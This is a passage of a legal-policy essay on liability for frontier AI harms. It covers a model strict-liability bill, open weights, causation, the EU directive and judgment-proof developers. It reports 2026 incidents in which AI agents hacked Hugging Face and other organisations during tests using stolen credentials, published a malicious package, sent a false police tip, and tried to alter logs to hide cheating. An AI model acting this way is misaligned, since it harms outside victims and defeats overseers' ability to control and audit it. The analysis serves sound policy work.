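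Read literally, the bill's ban on shifting liability would make insurance against these disasters unenforceable. It applies to any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a frontier developer, which is what an insurer promises to do in an ordinary liability policy. A court would probably read the ban as aimed at customers, since the problem described in the bill's findings is contracts between businesses, but one extra sentence exempting insurance would settle the question. The bill also doesn't require developers to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets, so a developer with almost nothing to lose could release the same model as one with $100 billion.

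### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run and alter a copy. As Ramakrishnan explains, a developer that keeps the weights private can watch for dangerous requests, suspend users and correct flaws it discovers later. Once it publishes them, it can do none of this, and malicious users can easily remove the safeguards it trained into the model.

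The bill may treat companies that publish their models' weights more leniently than those that don't. Its general rule covers all catastrophic harm that a frontier model causes, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. The clause on published weights covers only "reasonably foreseeable" harm within five years of release. A court would have to decide whether this clause replaces the general rule or applies alongside it. If it replaces the rule, a company could reduce its liability by publishing its weights. If both apply, the clause adds little.

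The word "foreseeable" would also bring back some of the argument about what the developer should have known. If criminals used a downloaded model to poison a city's water supply, the developer would say nobody could have predicted the attack. The victims would reply that attacks on infrastructure are an obvious danger of publishing a capable model, but if "foreseeable" is read that broadly, it excludes very little.

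Another defect is that the clause applies to a "high-capability AI model", which the bill never defines. The numbered definitions jump from 3 to 5, so the drafters probably deleted one and missed the places that used it. The exemptions for deployers and users use the same undefined term. A company that had published a dangerous model could argue that the clause does not cover it. The simplest fix is to write "frontier AI model" throughout.

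There is still a case for treating published weights more leniently, because the objection about benefits that a developer cannot collect is especially strong here. People who download a model often pay nothing. Ramakrishnan lists several public benefits: independent researchers can study a model's inner workings, a handful of companies have less power over the market, and American models may spread abroad in place of those from authoritarian rivals. A five-year limit on liability is also defensible. The copies will still exist in the sixth year, but other models will probably offer the same capabilities by then, so the original release adds less danger. Five years is a guess, and a shorter period might be enough in a field that moves this fast. A developer that considered even time-limited liability too risky could give the weights only to researchers it trusts, or to the operators of vulnerable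 systems before everyone else.

### Whether courts would reach this result without a statute

The bill declares frontier AI development abnormally dangerous so that judges don't have to decide the question. They would otherwise turn to the Restatements of tort law. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, from the 1970s, courts weigh the size of the risk, how severe the harm is likely to be, how much reasonable care reduces the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits the place where it happens, and its value to the community.

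Frontier AI easily meets the severity test if one accepts the warnings about pandemics. It plausibly meets the reasonable-care test, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe. The size of the risk is disputed, and location hardly matters for software that people use everywhere. The value of a general-purpose technology counts heavily against strict liability. A judge weighing these factors could decide for or against strict liability.

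The *Restatement (Third)* replaced the list with two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The first requirement is a problem for supporters of strict liability. A terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon isn't taking reasonable care, so the danger that supporters mention most often arguably doesn't count, though the danger that a model will escape its developer's control does.

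Whether frontier AI meets the requirement about common usage depends on how a court describes the activity. Only a few companies train frontier models, but millions of people use them. The Restatement's commentary treats power lines and gas mains as common even though a single utility may run them, because they reach most buildings in a town. A court could easily treat AI models as common for the same reason.

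Judges are also reluctant to hold sellers liable for what buyers do, even under negligence. The *Restatement (Third)*, in a passage Ramakrishnan quotes, warns against sending juries every claim that a seller of cars or guns should have screened its customers, and reports that car dealers have no duty to check whether a buyer has a driving licence. But in 1978 Alaska's highest court held a company strictly liable for the damage after thieves set off explosives it was storing. A developer that publishes a model's weights is more like the car dealer, while one that runs the model on its own computers resembles the explosives company, because it still holds the dangerous thing when the criminal uses it.

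A statute can settle most of this, but the ARCH Act leaves some of it open. The Act declares frontier development abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law", so companies could claim whatever limits the common law places on strict liability, including any for deliberate crimes by outsiders. The bill rules out the defence that the model acted on its own, and it should also state whether a developer can escape liability because a criminal intervened.

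### Three disasters under the bill

**A criminal misuses a model.** Suppose a man uses a chatbot to make a pathogen that kills 300 people. If their families can prove that the model caused the deaths, the developer must pay for all 300, even if its safeguards were the best in the industry and the man spent months getting around them. The families can also sue him under ordinary law, but he is unlikely to have much money.

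Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability for misuse with a less alarming example, in which a model teaches programming so well that a novice can break into other people's databases and steal cryptocurrency. There is nothing wrong with what the model does, and Ramakrishnan expects that virtually all courts would reject a rule that made its developer pay. The bill's thresholds would exclude the theft, but not a power grid shutdown by someone who had the same lessons. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer can't foresee every way to misuse a general-purpose model, which makes the risk hard to insure.

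The two examples differ in how much the model added. The man with the pathogen received help he could hardly have found elsewhere, whereas the pupil received lessons that books and courses also provide. The law could therefore make developers strictly liable for misuse only when the model gave the criminal a substantial ability that was not otherwise available. Developers can reduce that danger by testing for a short list of dangerous skills, refusing requests and suspending accounts. However, experts would then also dispute at trial whether the model had given the criminal such an ability.

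**A customer fine-tunes a model badly.** In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university carelessly fine-tunes its own copy of a model's weights to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Today the university may be liable for negligence. Ramakrishnan finds it hard to believe that a court would also hold the developer liable unless the developer had some reason to distrust the university. California's highest court reasoned similarly in 2012. It refused to make the manufacturer of a component that was not itself defective pay for harm from another company's finished product that contained it, partly because the manufacturer could hardly have insured against harm from every such product.

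The ARCH Act would reverse this result if the mistakes killed 100 patients within a year. The developer would owe the full damages, and the university would owe nothing under the bill, though victims could still sue it for negligence. The developer would have more trouble recovering its money, because the bill voids any promise by the university to reimburse it and provides for cost-sharing only among frontier developers.

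The Future of Life Institute's point about small businesses holds when the flaw was in the model from the start, but here the university introduced the flaw and could have avoided it more easily than anyone else. A developer facing this rule might stop customers from fine-tuning its models, or allow it only for the few it trusts. Without reducing what victims receive, the law could instead have the developer pay them first and then let it recover the money from a customer whose carelessness caused the harm. Under Rhode Island's bill, by contrast, the developer would not be liable if the company that modified the model could reasonably have foreseen what the model would do.

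**A model acts against its instructions.** This has already happened on a small scale, in the break-in at Hugging Face. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system used stolen credentials to get information it needed to finish a task. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three other organisations during tests. Jack Nelson, a security executive at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to a tiger's owner who had put no lock on the cage.

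Nelson's comparison is an argument from negligence, because it depends on the lock being missing. The ARCH Act would make developers liable however good the lock was. Under the bill, they could not defend themselves by arguing that a model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. The victim also does not have to show that the company had sold or released the model, which matters because these models escaped during testing.

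But the known break-ins fell far short of the ARCH Act's thresholds of 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI, and the Act would probably not have helped if it had. This is a serious weakness in the bill, because strict liability is easiest to defend when a model clearly malfunctions. Even Ramakrishnan's objection about lost benefits mostly doesn't apply in those cases. A better law would apply strict liability to clear malfunctions regardless of how much harm they cause, and keep the high thresholds for misuse and customers' mistakes.

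### The federal proposals

In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI safe. Experts doubt that existing law covers agents that act on their own. The proposals in Congress partly aim to fill that gap, and they differ over whom to hold liable and for which harms.

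| Proposal | Who would pay | Trigger | Standard | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Frontier developers | A catastrophe above the thresholds | Strict liability | Model bill for states |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators of AI agents | Hacking by an agent | Recklessness, in Hawley's description | Introduced in the Senate |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm to third parties by an agent | Easier to sue than today | Draft |
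| SAFE AI Act | Developers | A model's unintended action against a third party | No mention of fault in Hashim and colleagues' summary | Discussion draft |

Hawley's bill is the only one of the four that covers users as well as developers. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that it would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness. A developer that never investigated a danger might well be careless without being reckless. The bill would therefore add little to the negligence claims that people with physical injuries already have. It could do more for victims whose losses are purely financial, and Hawley's examples include a bank that has to shut down.

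The bill's criminal provisions concern the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which prosecutors use to charge hackers and which requires proof of intent. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, reports that Hawley and Murphy would extend the act to operators of AI agents. Legal experts told Tucker that without this change, prosecutors would struggle because there is no evidence that the companies designed their models to break into other networks. Senators from both parties supported civil and criminal liability at a hearing on 30 September, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that Congress should go further and adopt strict liability for developers.

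Trahan's CLAIM Act focuses on developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes its aim as making it easier to sue for damages, which Congress could do in several ways. It could remove the need to prove fault, require the developer to prove that it was careful, or only declare that developers owe a duty to people who never used their products. The last option would leave a victim of an unforeseen failure with the same difficulty as today.

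The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act is closest to a strict rule for malfunctions. The break-in at Hugging Face fits well with the unintended actions that Hashim and colleagues describe. The rule's scope depends largely on whose intention counts. If an action is unintended only when neither the developer nor the user wanted it, the developer isn't liable under the rule when a criminal orders a model to attack a hospital. If only the developer's intention matters, the rule covers nearly all misuse, and Ramakrishnan's objections apply in full. Models that a customer has fine-tuned badly raise a similar question, because the customer may have caused the harm without intending it.

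The sponsors can still settle this. When they published their outline in November, one of them, Representative Don Beyer, invited experts to comment on the forthcoming text, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so a state could add its own strict liability for catastrophes. A company might then face the federal rule if its agent breaks into a single business and a state's rule if its agent shuts down a power grid.

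## Proving causation and preserving evidence

Even under strict liability, victims have to prove that the developer's model caused their harm. A model is a but-for cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Courts also require proximate cause, meaning the harm must be closely enough connected to the danger that justifies liability. In a 1954 case from Washington State, blasting frightened the mink on a farm more than two miles away, and the mothers killed their young. The blasting was clearly a but-for cause, but the state's highest court refused to apply strict liability because frightening mink is not one of the dangers, such as flying rocks, that justify it for blasting.

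Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an incident that could raise the same issue. During a test that should have had no internet connection, the company's Mythos 5 model published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code. The package was up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that the model had never targeted, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. Publishing the package was a but-for cause of this break-in. It was probably a proximate cause too, since anyone who installs malicious code is an obvious victim of it. If the break-in had distracted the security company from an unrelated attack on one of its customers, a court might well find the customer's loss too remote.

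Strict liability makes one part of causation easier to prove. In a negligence case, the victim must prove that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the injury. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice after its developer skipped some safety tests. The victim has to show that the tests would have led the developer to fix the model or hold it back. Weil considers this very hard to show because the systems are so opaque. To prove causation under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the chatbot gave the advice and that the advice led to the injury.

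Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In a 1998 case about a drug overdose, a federal appeals court held that if an act is wrongful because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. In 1962 another court awarded full damages over a sailor who was lost overboard and whose captain had not tried to rescue him. The crew had last seen the sailor more than five hours before they noticed he was missing, and nobody could show that a search would have found him.

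This leniency usually depends on strong evidence of carelessness, which a strict liability case doesn't require. Ramakrishnan suspects that judges would either take carelessness into account without admitting it or, more speculatively, become stricter about causation and dismiss more claims against culpable developers. A drafter can reduce this risk by including a causation rule in the statute.

### An attack that used two models

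Suppose a man shuts down a city's power grid and causes $20 billion in damage. He used a chatbot that the developer in the running example operates on its own computers, a model he downloaded from another company, and a published manual for the grid's control software.

If an attacker needed one developer's chatbot to find a flaw in the software and another developer's downloaded model to write the code that exploited it, each model is a but-for cause of the harm. Under the ARCH Act's rule of joint and several liability, the victims could collect their full damages from either developer.

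If two models each gave an attacker everything he needed and he used both, neither developer would be liable under the but-for test, because each could say that the attack would have succeeded without its model. Courts have long rejected this argument when two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, merge and burn it down. They treat both fires as causes, and a statute should treat both models as causes too.

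The manual creates a harder problem, because if he could have carried out the attack with it alone, the models only saved him time. The victims must therefore prove what he would have managed without AI. They could run an experiment in which people of similar skill try the task with and without a model, but few victims could afford one, and the developer would dispute whether the participants' skill matched his.

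Investigators may also recover the code without learning which model wrote it. In 1948 California's highest court faced a similar problem in a case where two hunters had fired at the same moment and a pellet hit their companion's eye. The court made each hunter prove that the shot was not his, but both had been careless and both were in court. The rule fits less well when the code could have come from any of a dozen models, some made by companies that no American court can reach.

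Models from different companies have already interacted in this way. OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-5.6 Sol model, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left where anyone could find it. If OpenAI's model had used the token to cause damage, both developers' systems would have contributed.

### Four rules for doubtful cases

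Of 1,000 hypothetical releases like the developer's, 25 end in a $20 billion attack on a grid. Ten of those attacks would have failed without the model and fifteen would have succeeded anyway, but nobody can tell afterwards which are which. A precaution costing $80 million per release would reduce the ten to five. It would prevent an average of $100 million of harm per release, so it is worth taking.

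Under the ordinary rule, **all-or-nothing proof**, victims recover their full damages if the model more likely than not caused the harm, and nothing otherwise. Here the probability is 40%, so the developer never pays and has no reason to take the precaution. If the model had caused fifteen of the 25 attacks, the developer would pay for all 25, including the ten the model didn't cause.

**Proportional liability** makes the developer pay 40% of the damage, or $8 billion, after each attack. It pays an average of $200 million per release, which is exactly the harm its model causes. With the precaution, five attacks out of twenty happen only because of the model, so the developer's share should fall to 25%. Its average payment would then fall by $100 million, so it would choose to spend $80 million on the precaution. But if courts kept its share at 40%, the precaution would save only $40 million,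 and the developer would skip it. Proportional liability therefore needs evidence about the developer's precautions, which strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary. It also compensates the people whom the model did harm for less than half of their losses.

**Market-share liability** comes from a 1980 California case about DES, a drug that women took during pregnancy. Their daughters developed cancer years later and couldn't find out which company had made the pills. The court let them recover from the manufacturers in proportion to sales. That was reasonable because the pills were much the same whoever made them, whereas some AI models are far more dangerous than others. Under this rule, an AI developer with 40% of the market would save only $40 million by preventing $100 million of harm, and its competitors would save the other $60 million. A reckless company with few customers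 would pay little.

**A reversed burden of proof** requires the developer to show that its model made no difference. If it can never do so, it pays for all 25 attacks, which total $500 million on average. It takes the precaution because doing so saves it the full $100 million. However, $300 million of its bill comes from attacks it didn't cause, which could lead it to hold back a model worth releasing. The chance to avoid that $300 million also gives it a strong reason to keep records that could clear it. The law would have to require evidence about the particular attack. Otherwise, the developer could win every case by pointing out that most such attacks would have happened anyway.

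In 1970, California's highest court shifted the burden of proving causation to the defendants in a case where a father and son had drowned in a motel pool with no lifeguard. A lifeguard might have saved them, and would at least have seen what happened. The same reasoning applies to a developer that fails to log what its model does. A sensible statute would shift the burden to the developer when it has not kept the records the law requires, and use proportional liability when complete records still leave real doubt about causation.

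A company that publishes its model's weights can't log what people do with their copies. Ramakrishnan points out that this makes causation harder to prove and so gives developers a reason to choose the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, the chance that a jury will find the release careless discourages that choice, but strict liability lacks this deterrent. Reversing the burden of proof for every published model would go too far, because developers could rarely disprove causation. A drafter could instead reverse the burden only after the victims produce some evidence that the attacker used that model, such as a copy on his computer.

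### The European Union's directive

The European Union has adopted a milder version of the reversed burden in its revised Product Liability Directive. The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 law it replaces still covers older products. Member states must write the new directive into national law by the same date. Because a directive binds only governments, victims in a country that misses the deadline can't use the new rules directly against a developer.

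The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs that people use over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but it is arguable whether that exclusion applies when a company gives away a model's weights to promote its other services. Victims must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused their loss, but they don't have to prove fault.

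Several provisions help them do this:

- A victim who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
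- Once the victim has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage of a kind that typically follows from it.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the victim shows that they are likely.

The company can rebut all of these presumptions. The last one matters most for AI, and its value depends on how judges interpret "likely". If they read it as "more likely than not", the presumption will add almost nothing to ordinary proof, so they will presumably accept a lower probability. It is unclear whether 40% would be enough.

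The directive would do little for most victims of the grid attack. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use for work at all. Businesses that lost money would get nothing, and Hugging Face would have had no claim over the July break-in. A developer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. For a frontier model, the defence would reopen the question of fault, much as the word "foreseeable" does in the ARCH Act.

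In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people who sue for carelessness under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume a link between the defendant's fault and what the AI did. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025), so businesses harmed by AI still depend on each country's ordinary rules.

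### Who noticed the harm in 2026

A right to disclosure helps only a victim who knows whom to sue. Hugging Face detected the July break-in by itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explained how the company had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, but the company did not then know which model was responsible.

The intrusion at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and Hugging Face confirmed that its attacker had taken the same credentials. Hugging Face also found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation. The two companies had to compare records to establish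 who was behind the attack.

OpenAI had seen earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning its research network, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. Victims seeking punitive damages would want these records. The public knows about them because OpenAI chose to publish them.

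Anthropic's victims were in a worse position. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began to review 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations' systems, the earliest in April. It notified them on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had noticed nothing, although in the most serious case the model had got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. The review missed an incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company discovered this incident in August while collecting transcripts for the evaluation group METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

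Sometimes the victim has a record but doesn't understand it. On 18 July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it from Anthropic in October and then found it in their files, marked as spam. Outsiders can also find traces without being able to identify the source. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the research lab Transluce used data from the open web to uncover agents misusing government websites, but that some of the activity was "not clearly attributable to OpenAI".

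Liability gives a developer less reason to take precautions when victims don't notice harm or can't trace it to the developer. If victims will trace only a quarter of the harm, a precaution that prevents $100 million of it saves the developer $25 million in damages. The victims of a $20 billion blackout would notice it, but Hugging Face's experience suggests that they might know a great deal about how the attack worked and still not know whose model carried it out.

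### The incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from studying and disclosing the risks of their models. A company that tests thoroughly can use its tests to show that it took care. But the same tests may also help victims prove causation, and may show that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have had the same incentive to avoid testing. Regulators require testing in many dangerous industries, but Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for frontier AI.

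Strict liability only partly solves this. Evidence of carelessness no longer determines whether victims receive compensation, but it can still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Evidence of causation becomes more dangerous to the company, because causation is most of what victims still have to prove.

Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that good documentation reduces a responsible developer's liability. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that it can. The argument is convincing for negligence, where a developer can win by showing that it took care. Under strict liability, a record of care can't defeat a claim for compensation, so its main legal use would be to help the developer avoid punitive damages and get cheaper insurance.

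The events of 2026 don't fit the bleakest version of Ramakrishnan's warning. Anthropic searched for harm that nobody had complained about, told the victims, and published admissions that plaintiffs could quote against it, including that better checks and monitoring could have prevented the break-ins or made them less likely. But it started searching only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the damage was small. A company facing a $20 billion claim would have much more to lose by looking for harm. OpenAI brought in outside experts to assist its lawyers, which companies often do to keep an investigation's findings confidential in court.

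A law can help preserve evidence by requiring developers to log what their models do, including during internal tests. The logs would have to be kept where the models can't reach them, because OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating. Logging also reduces privacy, since the records would include people's conversations, so access should require a court order or a serious incident. Someone also has to read the logs. Anthropic had the transcript of its January incident for about seven months before anyone noticed what was in it.

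Mandatory incident reports would help with that only if the law also required developers to look for incidents, because a duty to report only what a company knows can give it a reason not to look. The state reporting laws also set their thresholds so high that they probably wouldn't have covered most of the incidents described here. A better rule would cover any unauthorised access to an outsider's system and require the developer to tell both the outsider and the government.

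Legislators could encourage companies to be candid by protecting what they disclose. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a plane crash out of lawsuits for damages, but lets victims use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI would stop lawyers from using a company's analysis of its own mistakes to win punitive damages. It would do less to ease companies' fear that disclosure will help victims prove causation, since victims could still use the logs that connect the model to the harm. Protecting the logs too would remove that fear, but it would leave many victims unable to prove their claims.

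With outside evaluators, finding evidence depends less on the developer's willingness to look for it. The UK AI Security Institute had its own evidence of Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions, which it observed and published. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), by Anthropic, confirms that these actions occurred in nine of 43 test runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had also deliberately left internet access on, so a liability law should specify who pays when an evaluator's choices contribute to the harm.

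Investigators who come in afterwards depend more on the company. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could redact their report, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. In a summary of the work, Greenblatt (2026) notes that OpenAI had defined the incident as the week of 7 to 13 July, which began after the June warning. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and examine their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A statute could grant that access and let the investigators, not the developer, choose the dates an investigation covers.

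## When the harm is larger than the company

Victims who can prove their case still need a defendant who can pay. A company is judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay the damages a court could award. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would bring a $100,000 judgment the same as one that would bring a $30,000 judgment, because either would take everything they own. More generally, a company with assets A that could cause harm H considers only the smaller of A and H.

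The developer in the running example has $100 billion. Suppose its model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution prevents an average of $5 billion of harm (0.5% of $1 trillion) but saves the developer only $500 million (0.5% of $100 billion). Under strict liability, the developer takes the precaution if it costs $400 million and skips it if it costs $600 million, although society would gain from it if it cost less than $5 billion.

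Strict liability gives the developer even less incentive to take precautions that would make a disaster smaller but no less likely. Suppose the developer could build an emergency shutdown system that would limit the damage to $200 billion. With a 1% chance of disaster, the system would spare outsiders $8 billion on average. But the developer would lose its $100 billion in a disaster with or without the system, so strict liability gives it no reason to pay for it.

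The developer's limited assets also distort its decision about whether to release the model. Even after the chance of disaster falls to 0.5%, the model causes an average of $5 billion of harm to outsiders, but the developer expects to pay only $500 million of it. It will therefore release a model that earns $600 million before damages. Shavell gives the example of an electric company with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

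In Shavell's model, a company with very few assets takes no care under strict liability, and the care it takes rises with its wealth. A developer with $100 billion would therefore take more care than one with $5 billion, even if their AI models were identical. Lawmakers can respond by raising the damages for smaller accidents, or by requiring insurance or minimum assets, both of which Shavell (2005) analyses in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. The problem also affects the choice between strict liability and negligence.

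### Whether negligence works better near insolvency

Shavell found that negligence gives a judgment-proof company a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does. Under negligence, a company that takes due care owes nothing even if the disaster happens, whereas under strict liability a precaution only makes it less likely that the company will lose everything. In the $1 trillion example, a developer that skips a precaution the court requires faces an average loss of $1 billion (1% of $100 billion), and one that takes it faces none, so the developer will spend up to $1 billion on the precaution, twice as much as under strict liability. If the precaution costs between $1 billion and $5 billion, the developer skips it under both rules.

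Ramakrishnan uses this argument against strict liability for AI catastrophes. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion of assets could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety regimes. The table adds the developer's average loss under each regime if it were liable for a disaster.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Average harm to outsiders | Developer's average loss | Cost plus average loss |
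|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

Society would do best with the comprehensive regime, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of harm. But under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime because its own total cost is lowest there, at $60 million.

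Ramakrishnan says that negligence liability would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes. This is true of the advanced regime if adopting it frees the developer from liability, because $50 million is less than $60 million. But it can't be true of the comprehensive regime, which costs $200 million, because the developer expects to lose only $100 million even if it takes no precautions.

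A court that applied the Learned Hand formula correctly would require the comprehensive regime, and the developer would then choose the basic regime and accept that a court would find it negligent. If the court required only the advanced regime, the developer would adopt it, and the chance of disaster would be half as large. But courts don't normally lower the standard of care because a defendant is short of money, and doing so would reward companies for having few assets.

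The case for the advanced regime also depends on what the developer expects from a jury. A developer that would certainly be liable with the basic regime would find the advanced one cheaper only if it thought a jury was more than 60% likely to clear it. That is a lot to expect after a $200 billion disaster, especially when the victims' lawyers can point to a better regime that the developer rejected. Ramakrishnan describes the developer's chance of escaping liability as small under the malfunction rule he favours. If that chance were 20%, the advanced regime would cost $70 million in all, so the developer would stay with the basic one.

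Ramakrishnan replies in effect that the stakes are so high that even a modest improvement in the odds would matter. The stakes are certainly high for the public, but the developer itself faces a 1% or 2% chance of losing $5 billion, so relatively small differences in cost determine what it does.

The result also depends heavily on the developer's wealth. Under strict liability, a developer with $100 billion of assets would face a total cost of $300 million with the comprehensive regime, $550 million with the advanced regime and just over $1 billion with the basic one. The developer would therefore choose the comprehensive regime, even though it could pay only half the damages. Strict liability leads to that choice whenever the developer has more than $37.5 billion. Negligence does so above $30 billion, provided the court requires the comprehensive regime and always clears a developer that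 adopts it. So strict liability can work well even when the harm is several times the developer's assets, if the precautions are cheap enough.

The argument for negligence is more convincing when the developer's choice affects the size of the disaster. Ramakrishnan describes a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% chance of disaster, but one would cause $1 trillion of damage and the other, which is more profitable, would cause $5 trillion. Under strict liability the developer goes bankrupt after either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence it might choose the safer one, because a jury could then decide it had been careful. The same reasoning applies to the emergency shutdown system.

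Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that good testing and safeguards might save the company after a disaster. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would weaken lawyers and compliance staff and leave more decisions to businesspeople and programmers. But under strict liability, the lawyer could still argue that safeguards make bankruptcy less likely. That argument fails only for safeguards that would reduce the damage but still leave more than the company could pay for.

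Negligence still has its usual weaknesses when the harm could bankrupt the developer, and strict liability can still stop some releases that negligence would allow. Suppose the model in the $1 trillion example would earn $300 million after the developer took the precaution. Strict liability would stop the release, because the developer would expect to pay $500 million in damages. Under negligence, the developer would release the model, imposing $5 billion of expected harm, unless it expected a jury to find the release itself careless.

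A statute could combine the two incentives by making every developer strictly liable but limiting what a careful one has to pay, say to half its assets. In the $1 trillion example, skipping the precaution would cost the developer an average of $1 billion, and taking it would cost $250 million plus the price of the precaution. The developer would spend up to $750 million on the precaution and would still pay something for the danger that remained. But a careful developer's victims would share $50 billion instead of $100 billion.

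All these calculations assume that the developer cares only about average profits and losses, that it estimates the risks correctly, and that victims can prove causation. They also leave out an effect that Shavell set aside for simplicity: money spent on safety can't be used to pay victims. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money, as most AI safety work does. But in the $1 trillion example, this effect raises the most the developer would spend under strict liability only from $500 million to about $502.5 million, far below the $1 billion under negligence.

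### Evidence from factories and laboratories

There is some direct evidence that companies take less care when somebody else will bear the loss. Under the American Superfund law of 1980, owners and operators of polluted sites must pay to clean them up, whether or not they were careless. When a subsidiary couldn't pay, federal courts in some regions held its parent company liable if the parent controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. Courts elsewhere did this only when the parent had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader approaches, so parents in the stricter regions gained protection that parents elsewhere already had.

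Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this ruling as a natural experiment. They compared factories in the two groups of regions between 1994 and 2003, using government data on 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. Where the parents had gained protection, releases of toxic waste into the ground rose 5–9% relative to the other plants over the next five years. Investment in cleaner production processes fell 15–17%. Output and employment did not measurably change, which suggests the companies were saving on precautions rather than expanding a dangerous activity. The effects were concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay their debts, as Shavell's model predicts.

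The increase in pollution came mainly from companies whose executives stood to gain from a more volatile share price. Stock options let executives gain from volatility because option holders share in large gains but not in large losses. If an AI developer pays its leaders mostly in options, they have a personal reason to accept a small chance of ruin, in addition to the company's reason for accepting it.

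The effect on AI companies would probably be in the same direction but not the same size. A 5–9% increase is modest, and the parents clearly did not abandon all precautions. But separate federal rules on hazardous waste still applied to the factories, and frontier AI has few comparable rules. Pollution also builds up steadily, and the company tends to have to pay for it eventually, whereas a developer can release several dangerous models before anything goes wrong. The study can't show whether negligence would have worked better, since the Superfund law imposed strict liability throughout.

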